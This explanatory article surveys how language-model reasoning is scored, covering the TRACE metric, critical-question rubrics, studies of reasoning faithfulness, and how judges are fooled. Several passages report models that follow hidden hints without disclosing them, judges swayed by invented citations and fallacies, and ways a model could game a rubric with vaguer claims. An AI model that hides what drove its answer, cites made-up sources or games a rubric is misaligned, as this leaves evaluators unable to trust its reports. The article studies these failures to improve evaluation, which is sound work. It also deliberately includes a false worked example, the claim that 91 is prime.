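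Kim and Yang also compared individual right and wrong answers within six subject areas. Right answers scored higher on average in all six, but the gaps were small, ranging from 0.038 in business, economics and law to 0.071 in the natural sciences.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-Turbo both answered 99 per cent correctly, but their average TRACE scores were 0.751 and 0.620. That difference of 0.131 is nearly twice the largest gap in score between right and wrong answers, so a pass mark set for one model would not suit the other.

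### Easy questions and confident prose

The difficulty of the questions could explain much of the correlation. A model can usually answer an easy question correctly in a few plain statements, but on a hard one it tries alternatives, expresses doubt and is wrong more often. TRACE would then be higher on easy benchmarks even if it couldn't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) similarly reports that traces contained a higher density of hypotheses as mathematics problems got harder.

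Kim and Yang point out that the correlation also holds within each model, ranging from 0.783 to 0.914. This rules out the explanation that some models write in a style TRACE favours and are also more accurate. But each of those correlations is still calculated across 39 benchmarks of very different difficulty.

As a partial check, the table compares the seven models on the same group of benchmarks, using the averages in Kim and Yang's results.

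| Benchmark group | Range of accuracy | Correlation across seven models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 37–77% | 0.9 |
| MMLU (college science, medicine and mathematics) | 73–94% | 0.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions in 14 subjects) | 70–84% | 0.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 32–92% | 0.3 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level, many subjects) | 38–62% | 0.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 95–99% | About 0 |
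| ARC (school science) | 81–98% | −0.2 |

Seven models are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, and on GSM8K the models hardly differ in accuracy. Still, most of the correlations are below 0.741, and they vary widely. The relationship between TRACE score and accuracy looks real on GPQA but weak on AIME, where DeepSeek-R1 answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32 per cent, with nearly identical average TRACE scores of 0.581 and 0.582.

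A better test would compare right and wrong traces for the same question. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) had ten models answer each mathematics or science question 16 times. They then subtracted the question's average from each measurement, which left only the differences between attempts at the same question. Kim and Yang report no such test of TRACE.

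### Does hesitation predict mistakes?

Some evidence supports TRACE's penalty for hesitation. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) found that tentative words such as "might" and "could", and phrases such as "I think", were more common in incorrect reasoning. Feng and colleagues found that, on the same question, most models were less accurate when they spent more of the trace reviewing earlier steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception on mathematics, where it was more accurate when it reviewed more.

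The relationship between expressing doubt and being correct weakens when researchers compare traces on the same question. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to label behaviours in 15,282 traces from 15 models. Across all questions given to text-only models, traces that expressed doubt were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than traces that did not.

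The researchers then had two versions of a small Qwen model answer 250 mathematics problems eight times each and compared attempts at the same problem. For the version trained to reason at length, expressing doubt made almost no difference to accuracy (+0.6 points). For the ordinary version, traces with doubt were still right 9.4 points less often. The second comparison used fewer models and only one subject, so the change is not purely an effect of difficulty, but it is what one would expect if models mostly express doubt on hard questions. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), which also compared traces on the same items, found denser hedging in wrong attempts on one task but no statistically significant difference on another.

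Nyandwi and colleagues also found that self-correction was associated with a gain of 26.7 points for the reasoning version. TRACE would often label a self-correction as monitoring, a state that scores 0, although it counts a move from monitoring to a claim as a good transition. Confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning was one of the strongest signs of a correct answer. GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it judged this match, so the effect may be exaggerated. Distinguishing matched from mismatched confidence is still useful, because TRACE gives the same labels to justified and unnecessary doubt.

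Words such as "wait" and "but" at the start of a sentence do not reliably show that a model is still reconsidering its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) compared how often such markers appeared before and after a model had settled on its answer, and both words were among the most frequent in each case.

Many mistakes come with no hesitation, at least in final answers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0 per cent against 40.2 per cent), so a hedge is some evidence of error. But 75.3 per cent of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and a scorer who trusted every unhedged answer would have accepted them.

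### Rules chosen to fit the results

Kim and Yang chose the good and bad transitions by trying many possible lists, calculating how well each version of the score correlated with benchmark accuracy, and keeping the version with the highest correlation that also fitted the theories of Toulmin and Flavell. They picked the 0.7 weight in a similar way, because it gave nearly the best results in two of their experiments.

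The reported correlation of 0.741 therefore comes from the same results that helped to choose the rules, and some of it may reflect chance patterns in those 39 benchmarks. The transition score makes up only 30 per cent of the total, which limits how much it could have inflated the correlation. A new test would probably still find a positive correlation. Kim and Yang could check this by choosing the rules on half the benchmarks and testing them on the other half, ideally with models that weren't used to choose the rules.

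Choosing rules for the highest correlation can also make the problem of difficulty worse. If hesitation is common on hard benchmarks, this method will favour rules that penalise it, whether or not hesitation makes an individual answer less likely to be right. The rules also depend on which models the researchers tested, and newer models may hesitate differently.

### Agreement with a judge

Kim and Yang compared TRACE with a language-model judge on open-ended questions without an answer key. GPT-4.1 chose the better of two responses, one from DeepSeek-R1 and one from QwQ-32B. It chose the response whose reasoning trace had the higher TRACE score 64 per cent of the time in mathematics, 56 per cent in coding and 50 per cent, the same as chance, in creative writing.

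TRACE's result on mathematics is less impressive because picking the model with the shorter trace should have done almost as well. Picking the longer trace matched the judge 37 per cent of the time, so picking the shorter one should have matched it about 63 per cent of the time. The judge's choices are also an uncertain standard, given GPT-4.1's weak results on *ArgBench*'s tests of argument quality.

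Kim and Yang say the agreement is moderate partly because TRACE can't check facts and partly because it handles some kinds of text badly, such as code and stories. They recommend TRACE for tasks that depend more on reasoning than recall, and advise caution on other tasks. They also tried it as a training reward, alongside a separate reward for correct answers.

The paper describes TRACE as a complement to other evaluation methods, not a replacement. This is fair, and more cautious than the abstract, which concludes that "logically sound reasoning leads to higher-quality answers". TRACE doesn't measure soundness, and a correlation cannot show causation.

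TRACE takes about ten seconds per trace on an ordinary processor, so an evaluator can run it on every answer. If one model's average drops suddenly, its questions may have become harder or its style may have changed, and the evaluator could then read some of the traces. A low score on an individual answer may be a reason to look more closely, but the chemistry case shows why high-scoring answers still need to be checked for truth.

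## Scoring a model's answers to critical questions

TRACE and the ten-criterion sheet both score a text as it stands, so the writer has no chance to add what is missing. In a classroom, a teacher would ask for it. The philosopher Douglas Walton developed this questioning into a method, in which an evaluator identifies the type of argument, asks the standard questions for that type, and judges the argument by the replies. Researchers have tried the method on language models.

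### One type of argument and its questions

Walton called the types *argumentation schemes*. A scheme is a common pattern of everyday reasoning, such as argument from analogy, from consequences or from expert opinion. Each has a list of *critical questions* about the points where arguments of that type tend to fail. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, works through the scheme for expert opinion. A bike-lane argument of this type might run:

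> Lee is an expert in road safety.
> Lee says that protected lanes would cut injuries on Mill Road.
> Therefore protected lanes would cut injuries on Mill Road.

The table applies Walton's six questions to Lee.

| Topic | Critical question | A reply that would damage the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | How credible is Lee as an expert? | Lee finished training last month |
| Field | Is Lee an expert in the right field? | Lee designs bridges |
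| Opinion | What exactly did Lee say? | Only that lanes "can" cut injuries |
| Trustworthiness | Is Lee personally reliable? | Lee's firm would build the lanes |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? | Most expect no change |
| Backup evidence | What evidence does Lee have? | None for roads like this one |

Walton treats the argument as *defeasible*, meaning a listener may accept its conclusion for now but should give it up if a good objection appears. Once someone asks one of the six questions, the listener should stop relying on the argument until its author answers adequately. Each adequate answer strengthens the argument.

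A damaging reply weakens the support for a conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Lee's word is weaker evidence if Lee's firm would build the lanes, but the lanes might still cut injuries. Good replies don't prove the conclusion either, since Lee could be qualified, honest and well informed, agree with other engineers, and still be wrong. Walton cites a 2010 book by David Freedman, who estimated that about two thirds of the findings in leading medical journals turned out to be wrong.

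It is less clear whether a question alone should suspend an argument or the questioner also needs evidence. Someone who asks whether Lee is honest should arguably give a reason for doubt first. Carneades, a computer model of argument that Walton helped to develop, handles this separately for each question. A rubric for language models also needs a rule for this, because a judge can easily raise any number of groundless doubts.

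Other schemes have their own questions. Those for an argument that an action will have good results include whether the results are likely and whether bad ones might outweigh them, according to *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to generate critical questions with language models. Evaluators who want to write new questions have less guidance because, according to *Critical Questions Generation* (2024), nobody had yet found a workable test of which critical questions are valid.

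### Marking the replies

A scorer can mark each reply on Govier's three criteria for a cogent argument. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, lists the matching faults as a problematic premise, an irrelevant reason and a hasty conclusion. Suppose the author answers the question about evidence by saying that injuries fell on two trial streets. The reply is relevant, and it is acceptable if the listener has good reason to believe the figures, but two streets are not sufficient evidence for a forecast about Mill Road.

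This is fairer to short answers than the ten-criterion sheet, where the one-sentence bike-lane argument lost 12 points for omitting parts its author might have been able to supply. The questions also depend on the type of argument, so a writer who relies on an expert has to defend the expert, while one who relies on consequences has to defend a forecast. But if the scorer misidentifies the type, the writer has to answer questions about an argument they didn't make.

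### Nine models defend their moral verdicts

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used this method to test nine models on 200 moral dilemmas. They took the dilemmas from the part of a benchmark called MoralChoice in which no action is clearly preferable. The test had four phases:

1. The model gave a verdict in its own words, and the researchers saved its reasoning trace and its justification as separate texts.
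2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main type of argument in each text, usually from a list of thirteen, and rewrote the critical questions for that type to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions, once to defend the trace and once to defend the justification.
4. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, marked the answers.

The judges gave each answer a mark from 1 (criterion not met) to 3 (fully met) for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. They then marked the whole defence on the same three criteria. The paper calls the sufficiency of a single answer "grounds", a word Toulmin uses differently. The judges also marked whether the model kept a steady position, but this did not count towards the score.

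Two judges marking two texts from each of nine models on each of 200 dilemmas would give 7,200 sets of marks. GPT-5.4's traces were encrypted, which removed 400, and refusals and technical faults removed another 22, leaving 6,778.

A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on any criterion. The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed 89.6 per cent of the time, and a person settled the other 352 cases. Since only 18.2 per cent of the sets of marks contained a failure, the judges would often have agreed by chance. If each judge failed defences at about that rate, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was roughly 0.65. The judges agreed least on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, the two models that failed most often and produced most of the failures. Agreement on these models was about 70 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.4 by the same reasoning.

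| Model | Defences that failed | Average mark (0 to 1) | Dilemmas where the type of argument changed between trace and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0% | 0.89 | Trace encrypted |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3% | 0.80 | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3% | 0.79 | 21.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5% | 0.80 | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 0.75 | 20.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3% | 0.83 | 23.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8% | 0.74 | 33.5% |
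| Llama 3.3 | 50.6% | 0.71 | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8% | 0.79 | 37.5% |

Every model failed on relevance less than 0.5 per cent of the time, and failures on acceptability were also rare. Most failures were on sufficiency, but the two outlying models failed in different ways. Claude usually failed on the defence as a whole, which was insufficient 51.1 per cent of the time, while Llama more often gave insufficient individual answers (46.9 per cent).

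Part of Llama's result comes from a technical fault. The model often did not follow the required answer format, so the program treated its whole response as the trace. Claude was one of the judges of its own defences, but GPT-5.4 failed them on overall sufficiency about as often as Claude did, so self-judging probably does not explain the high failure rate.

Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro had the same average mark, although Claude failed almost thirteen times as often. Claude's higher marks for acceptability offset its lower marks for sufficiency.

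### Hedging under questioning

Length did not explain the failures. The median defence was 738 words long when the individual answers scored low on sufficiency and 767 when they scored high. The low-scoring defences contained words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often (13.4 per thousand words against 8.8 in the others) and were more likely to include a phrase such as "I think" or "unclear" (27.1 per cent against 18.7 per cent). Counting words is crude, since "may" can express permission as well as doubt, but the difference was large and also appeared for overall sufficiency.

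Henselmans and colleagues conclude that the models usually narrowed their claims under questioning without withdrawing them. Outright contradiction or abandonment of the original position appeared in only 2.1 per cent of the sets of marks.

Narrowing a claim can be the right response. Suppose a model recommends bike lanes on every main road and, when asked about ambulances, replies that the hospital route might need an exception. That could be a sensible correction or a way to avoid defending the recommendation. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric shows only that a claim was narrowed, not whether the change was justified. They searched the defences for explicit concessions such as "you're right", but 96.7 per cent contained none, and the rest were inconclusive.

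TRACE gives low marks to qualifiers wherever they appear, but here a model could give a conditional verdict at the start without penalty and lost marks mainly for conditions it added later. A model could therefore probably raise its score by starting with a vaguer claim or refusing to concede a good objection, neither of which would improve its advice. The researchers suggest testing models in situations where the people affected take part and can accept or reject a concession.

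The researchers chose dilemmas with no answer key because they wanted a standard that would work where people disagree about what is right. But without a key, the experiment can't show whether well-defended verdicts are right more often than badly defended ones. A model that could defend either side of every dilemma equally well would earn high marks whichever side it took.

### The trace and the justification

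For all eight models with readable traces, the reasoning was easier to defend than the polished justification that followed it. The advantage was small, at most 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1 for any criterion when the researchers pooled the models, but it was statistically significant for every criterion except the relevance of individual answers.

The set-up may have helped the models defend their traces, because the researchers pasted the trace back into the conversation for that task, so the model could see both texts. When defending its justification, it could see only that text. The researchers did not test how much this mattered. Trace length seems less important, because the text they used as Claude's trace was shorter than its justification and still better defended. That text and Gemini's were both summaries from the providers, so for these two models the comparison does not involve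 the original trace.

The type of argument also changed between trace and justification in at least a fifth of the dilemmas for every model. In the most common type, the writer recommends an action because it serves a goal that reflects some value, such as honesty. Its share fell from about 72 per cent of traces to 67 per cent of justifications, while arguments from consequences rose from about 8 to 16 per cent. Henselmans and colleagues think models switch to arguments from consequences because these are easier to defend in a short text. Some of the changes may reflect inconsistent labelling, since one model did all the classifying and the two types can be hard to tell apart.

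The researchers warn that anyone who reads only the justifications will overestimate how much models reason from consequences. The warning is fair if the traces record how the models reached their verdicts, but whether they do is a separate question.

### Does written reasoning show what produced the answer?

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more exact definition, in which the prompt should influence the answer only through the written steps.

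A common test adds a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that a professor favours answer B. If the model then changes its answer to B, a faithful trace should acknowledge the hint. In 2025, researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026) repeated the test in *Lie to Me* on twelve open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

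Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then searched the traces and the visible answers separately for keywords related to the hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, the results were:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", and a trace can mention a hint without admitting its influence, so the table may overstate the share of traces that openly admit it. The gap between traces and answers is still a problem for a test that starts from the justification. If a model chose B because a professor favoured it but defended B with an argument about chemistry, the critical questions would all be about chemistry and would miss the professor's influence.

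Reading the whole trace does not fully solve this. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probes could predict whether it would use a hint, and they were as accurate as a language model that read the complete trace.

Readers also have trouble telling which steps in a trace affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each step for small Qwen models working on mathematics problems. They had the model continue from each point in a trace 50 times and counted how often it reached the original answer. They counted a step as important if it changed that share by more than ten percentage points. In one trace, two steps began with "Alternatively" and suggested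 looking for a mistake. The first made no difference, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Only 1.8 per cent of steps in the main test set made any difference. When Du and colleagues asked language-model judges to find these steps from the text, the best judge reached about a ninth of the score achievable given the uncertainty in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half of the achievable score on traces with wrong answers, but only 10 to 20 per cent on traces with right ones. A step that made no difference by this measure can still be logically necessary, because the model might have been certain to write it anyway. The results therefore don't justify deleting such steps, but they suggest that judges are often guessing when they say which step was decisive.

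The researchers also tested a hint on moral questions, giving one of the small models 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people had blamed the narrator. Without a hint, 58 per cent of the traces contained at least one step that mattered. When a hint suggested that the narrator was not at fault, the model agreed 95 per cent of the time, and only 15 per cent of the traces contained such a step. In most cases, then, the hint had determined the model's verdict before it began reasoning.

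Larger models may behave differently, but the same caution applies to the nine models' defences. Good replies to critical questions show that a model can support its verdict, but they don't show that those reasons led to it. Such replies may be enough for someone deciding whether to take the advice, but not for someone who wants to predict what the model will do in the next dilemma.

### Must premises be true, or only acceptable?

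Henselmans and colleagues took a side in a long dispute about what makes a premise good enough when they used Govier's criteria. The traditional view was that a good argument needs true premises. The philosopher Charles Hamblin attacked this view in *Fallacies* (1970), and *The Truth about Orangutans* (Tindale, 2003) describes one of Hamblin's examples. Someone argues that oranges are good for orangutans because of the dietary supplements they contain. The premise is true, but it would have been no use in an argument between two ancient Romans, who had never heard of vitamins. Hamblin called truth and validity "onlookers' concepts" because they presuppose a view from outside the argument, which nobody taking part in it has.

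Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair adopted acceptability as a standard for premises in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. They held that calling a premise false criticizes its substance, not the argument's logic. For Govier, a premise is acceptable if it would be reasonable for the person addressed to accept it, for instance because it is common knowledge or a suitable authority supports it. *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (Allen, 2013) examines her reasons. One is that past scientists often reasoned well from beliefs that later proved false, and it seems unreasonable to say that none of their arguments was cogent.

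Johnson later changed his mind. In *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998), he points out that theorists who drop the truth requirement still use the idea of truth. He and Blair, for example, had defined inconsistent premises as ones that cannot be true together. Tindale replies that using the word this way does not commit anyone to requiring true premises, and that defenders of the requirement have no satisfactory account of what truth is. The second objection matters less for a rubric, because a scorer can look up the number of injuries on Mill Road without first settling what truth is.

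Allen proposes keeping both standards. An argument is good only if its premises are true, and good relative to an audience only if that audience has adequate reason to accept them as true. Past scientists whose premises were false can then get credit for reasoning responsibly.

Scoring a premise for acceptability can give a different mark from scoring it for truth. Suppose injuries on the trial streets fell by 4 per cent, but the city's official report misprints this as 40. A response that cites the report's figure has an acceptable premise, because people can normally rely on official figures, but it would fail a truth check against the original records. A response that gives the correct 4 per cent without a source would pass the truth check, but a reader with no other information would have little reason to believe it.

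A rubric that uses acceptability has to specify an audience, because a traffic engineer might reject a figure that a resident could reasonably believe. Acceptability takes little work to judge, since a scorer can often rely on the text and general knowledge. A truth criterion gives the same mark for every audience, but it takes more work to apply, and some premises can't be checked. No record could establish that keeping a promise matters more than sparing someone's feelings, so acceptability was a reasonable choice for moral dilemmas.

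It is less suitable for factual advice, where a false premise can do harm even if it was reasonable to believe. Henselmans and colleagues say their method catches defences that rest on false premises, but the judges could recognise a falsehood only if it conflicted with the dilemma, another part of the defence or something they already knew. A rubric with separate rows for acceptability and truth would let a judge mark the figure from the misprinted report as wrong without blaming the writer for trusting an official source.

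## How a false argument earns a high mark, and how to test for it

The misprinted injury figure could fool a careful scorer because an official report backed it up. But a false argument can also score well when one line of arithmetic refutes it. Here is an example:

> 91 is prime. It is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and any number under 100 with no such divisor is prime, because a composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. So this is certain, unless a small divisor was missed.

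A prime number has no divisors except 1 and itself, while a composite number has at least one other. The correct reply is much shorter:

> 91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime.

On the ten-criterion sheet, the two texts get these marks:

| Criterion | False argument | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 3 | 3 |
| Grounds | 3 | 3 |
| Warrant | 3 | 0 |
| Backing | 3 | 0 |
| Qualifier | 3 | 0 |
| Rebuttal | 3 | 0 |
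| Clarity | 3 | 3 |
| Relevance | 3 | 3 |
| Logic | 3 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **18** |

This scorer noticed that 91 is not prime, and the false argument still won by 9 points. A scorer who missed the error would have given it 30 out of 30. The correct reply would win only if accuracy were worth more than 12 points instead of 3.

The 3 for logic is open to dispute, because the claim follows only if the scorer accepts the argument's rule about divisors. A scorer who rejected the rule could give logic a 0, but the total would still be 24.

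The error is easy to overlook because the argument is nearly right. The square root of 91 is about 9.5, so the fact about square roots requires checking 2, 3, 5 and 7, but the argument leaves out 7. Of the 25 numbers from 2 to 99 that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide, 22 are prime. The rule fails only for the other three, 49, 77 and 91, so a scorer who tried it on a few numbers could easily conclude that it works.

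### Seven faults that a rubric can reward

The argument about 91 combines several faults that also occur separately. The table lists seven faults, the part of the sheet each one satisfies, and a check that would expose it.

| Fault | Example | What it satisfies | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Injuries fell by 40 per cent", when they fell by 4 | Grounds | The city's injury records |
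| Warrant that does not hold | "Any number under 100 with no such divisor is prime" | Warrant, and logic if the scorer accepts the rule | A counterexample, such as 49 |
| True backing that does not support the warrant | The fact about square roots | Backing | Working out which rule the fact does support |
| Invented source | A road-safety study that nobody wrote | Grounds or backing | A search for the study |
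| Weak objection, chosen because it is easy to answer | "The lanes would fail if nobody used them, but cyclists say they will" | Rebuttal | An opponent's best objection |
| Decorative qualifier | "So this is certain" | Qualifier | Comparing the word with the strength of the evidence |
| Good marks outweighing one fatal error | 27 out of 30 for the argument about 91 | The total | Reading the lowest mark before the total |

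### Mistakes that the scorer shares

A false premise is hardest to catch when the scorer accepts it too. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) describes a small experiment in which a language-model judge marked computer programs. In one case the judge identified the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave that behavior as a reason for full marks. When Gozel asked the same model to write the program itself, it usually made a similar mistake.

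The same pattern appears when judges mark proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a judge without a reference solution marked too generously on problems it couldn't solve. Of the 20 largest disagreements over marks, 80 per cent involved proofs that were presented in a sophisticated way but contained fundamental logical errors. An evaluator can easily check for this weakness by asking the judge to answer the questions itself before it marks other answers.

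An explanation can also change how a judge assesses an answer, even when the answer stays the same. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images. With the image, question and answer fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted their judgements about as much, on average, as a deliberate attempt to persuade them.

### Judges faced with fallacies

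A fallacy is a pattern of argument that seems convincing but gives the conclusion little or no support. The warrant about 91 is a fallacy because it treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. No prime above 5 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, but neither are some numbers that aren't prime. The wrong chemistry answer that scored 0.86 on TRACE also depended on a false warrant.

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested whether fallacious arguments could make language models abandon correct answers. They kept only cases in which the model knew the answer and did not accept the wrong one when it was stated without an argument. They then presented the model with up to three arguments for the wrong answer, based on one of ten fallacies. On one set of questions, GPT-4 withstood 85 per cent of attacks using red herrings (irrelevant distractions) but only 39 per cent of those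 appealing to authority. Llama 3.1 405B withstood 19 per cent of attacks using equivocation, in which a word changes its meaning partway through. DeepSeek-V3 withstood 90 per cent of attacks on average.

These are old models, tested in mid-2025, and they were defending their own answers rather than marking someone else's. The arguments also used invented facts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a fallacy from that of a false premise. Still, the results suggest that a wrong answer is more likely to mislead a model when it comes with an argument, since every model had already resisted the same wrong answer without one.

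People may be no better than language models at judging logic. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people and language models rated the logic of comments with and without fallacies. People rated the sound comments higher than the fallacious ones, but they rated the fallacious ones higher than any model did. Labels showing a comment's source affected people's ratings of fallacious comments but barely changed the models' ratings. Replacing a language-model judge with an untrained person could therefore make the scoring of logic worse.

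### Sources that do not exist

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with citations made up by language models, and notes that lawyers, clerks and judges still check citations largely by hand.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well invented sources sway language-model judges. They took 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. They added fake citations and scholarly jargon to the wrong answers and left the correct ones plain. In a separate TruthfulQA test, the wrong answers had confident wording and the correct ones had hedges. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

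| Judge | Wrong answer has confident wording | Wrong answer has fake citations | Fake citations, with a warning to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

As a judge, Gemma did no better than chance when the wrong answer had fake citations. The questions probably don't explain this, because Gemma was right 93 per cent of the time when the wrong answer only sounded confident.

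Yin and colleagues warned judges in advance that citations might sway them. They also tried asking the judge to review its own decision afterwards, which helped less. Of Claude's 106 wrong choices, the review corrected 28 and the warning corrected 62. In a typical failure, Claude recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still found its original decision unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

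Real citations can cause errors too. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, paired true and false claims with real and invented citations. All seven models made more errors on claims with a citation of either kind than on claims without one. The largest increase came from invented citations attached to true claims, so believing false claims does not account for all the errors.

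An automatic look-up can be an unreliable way to catch invented sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the look-up agreed with people's labels on only 46 per cent of a hand-checked sample. It couldn't distinguish a source that did not exist from one that its databases did not cover. The researchers also had to define "fake". They counted a real work with the wrong year as real, but a real title with another work's authors as fake. A rubric that penalises invented sources needs a similar rule, or two scorers could disagree about a misdated study.

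### Real sources that do not support the claim

A real source may not support the claim it is cited for. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered citations in American court documents in two ways and asked 14 configurations of language models whether each citation supported the text. When the citation pointed to a different case, the models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the errors. When it pointed to a different page of the right case, they caught only 37 to 61 per cent of the errors in court opinions, even though they could read that page. They usually missed these errors because they accepted the page for being about the same topic.

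Models that caught more wrong pages also tended to reject more correct citations. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages, at 61 per cent, but rejected 35 per cent of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest and rejected only 4 per cent of the correct citations. Some of the apparent misses may be sound judgements, because a few of the substituted pages may have supported the text. Legal analysts who checked a small sample of court-opinion citations agreed with the intended labels 88 per cent of the time.

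The fact about square roots in the argument about 91 is backing of this kind. It is true and on topic, so a scorer who only asks whether it concerns prime factors will accept it. To find the fault, the scorer has to derive the rule from the fact and see that 7 is missing.

Sources also go out of date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on answers that cited internet standards after newer ones had replaced them. When the judges saw only the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations, GPT-5.5 caught 23 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17. When they also saw a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old document as still in force, Gemini caught 1 and the other two caught 9 each. The judges still had the evidence of the replacement, but they mostly passed the answers without comment.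 Giving a judge a reference can therefore introduce a false premise into its reasoning.

### Objections and qualifiers

The argument about 91 ends with "unless a small divisor was missed", and one was missed. It still gets full marks for its rebuttal, because the sheet has no item for whether the condition holds. A scorer could find out by dividing 91 by the next prime, 7.

In other arguments the writer deliberately chooses a harmless rebuttal. "The lanes would fail if nobody used them, but cyclists say they will" gives a condition and deals with it, but leaves out ambulances. A more aggressive version is the straw man, which misstates the opposing view to make it easier to attack. Llama 3.1 405B withstood only 46 per cent of the straw-man attacks in Shen and colleagues' experiment, on the same questions as before. Scorers can guard against these tactics by writing down the strongest objection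 they know before reading the text, or by asking someone who disagrees with the claim.

A qualifier is decorative if it has no connection to the evidence, like "certain" in the argument about 91. Judges often miss it when a claim is worded more strongly than its evidence allows. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven language-model judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims to make them go further. The judges changed their verdict 44.5 per cent of the time when an edit widened a claim with a stronger quantifier, but only 21 per cent of the time when an edit removed a hedge such as "may".

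Most of the seven models were small or inexpensive, so the best current ones may do better. But the result is a problem for a scoring sheet that gives 3 points for a qualifier, because a judge can be good at finding the word "may" and poor at noticing how much the claim depends on it. An evaluator with many answers can check the qualifiers directly by collecting all the claims a model called certain and counting how many were true.

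### One error among many good marks

A fatal error lowers the score of the argument about 91 by only 3 points on the ten-criterion sheet. Judges that follow a more detailed marking scheme can also be too generous. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four language models marked 224 mathematics answers by high-school students. The best model gave the same mark as an expert on 38 per cent of the answers and was at least two points out on 26 per cent. A second person who re-marked 50 of the answers matched the expert on 82 per cent and was never two points out.

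The researchers examined the 64 answers that Gemini 3 Pro misgraded by at least two points. The most common problem, in 26 cases, was misjudging how severely to penalise an error, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, Gemini was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Gemini was off by two or more points on 13 per cent of solutions written by language models, compared with 29 per cent of the students' solutions. The lower rate is encouraging for evaluators of AI reasoning, but it is still high.

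Some errors lose no marks because no criterion covers them. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts it in Asia. The answer still earned full marks under a rubric that a language model had written for the question.

Treating every error as fatal would mark some arguments too low. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* describes an automatic grader that could penalise one flaw twice, withholding the marks for several steps and then deducting more for a major error. Proofs that made substantial progress could score 0 out of 7. A scorer has to judge whether the claim still holds without the faulty step, which a sum of marks can't show.

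### The matched-pair test

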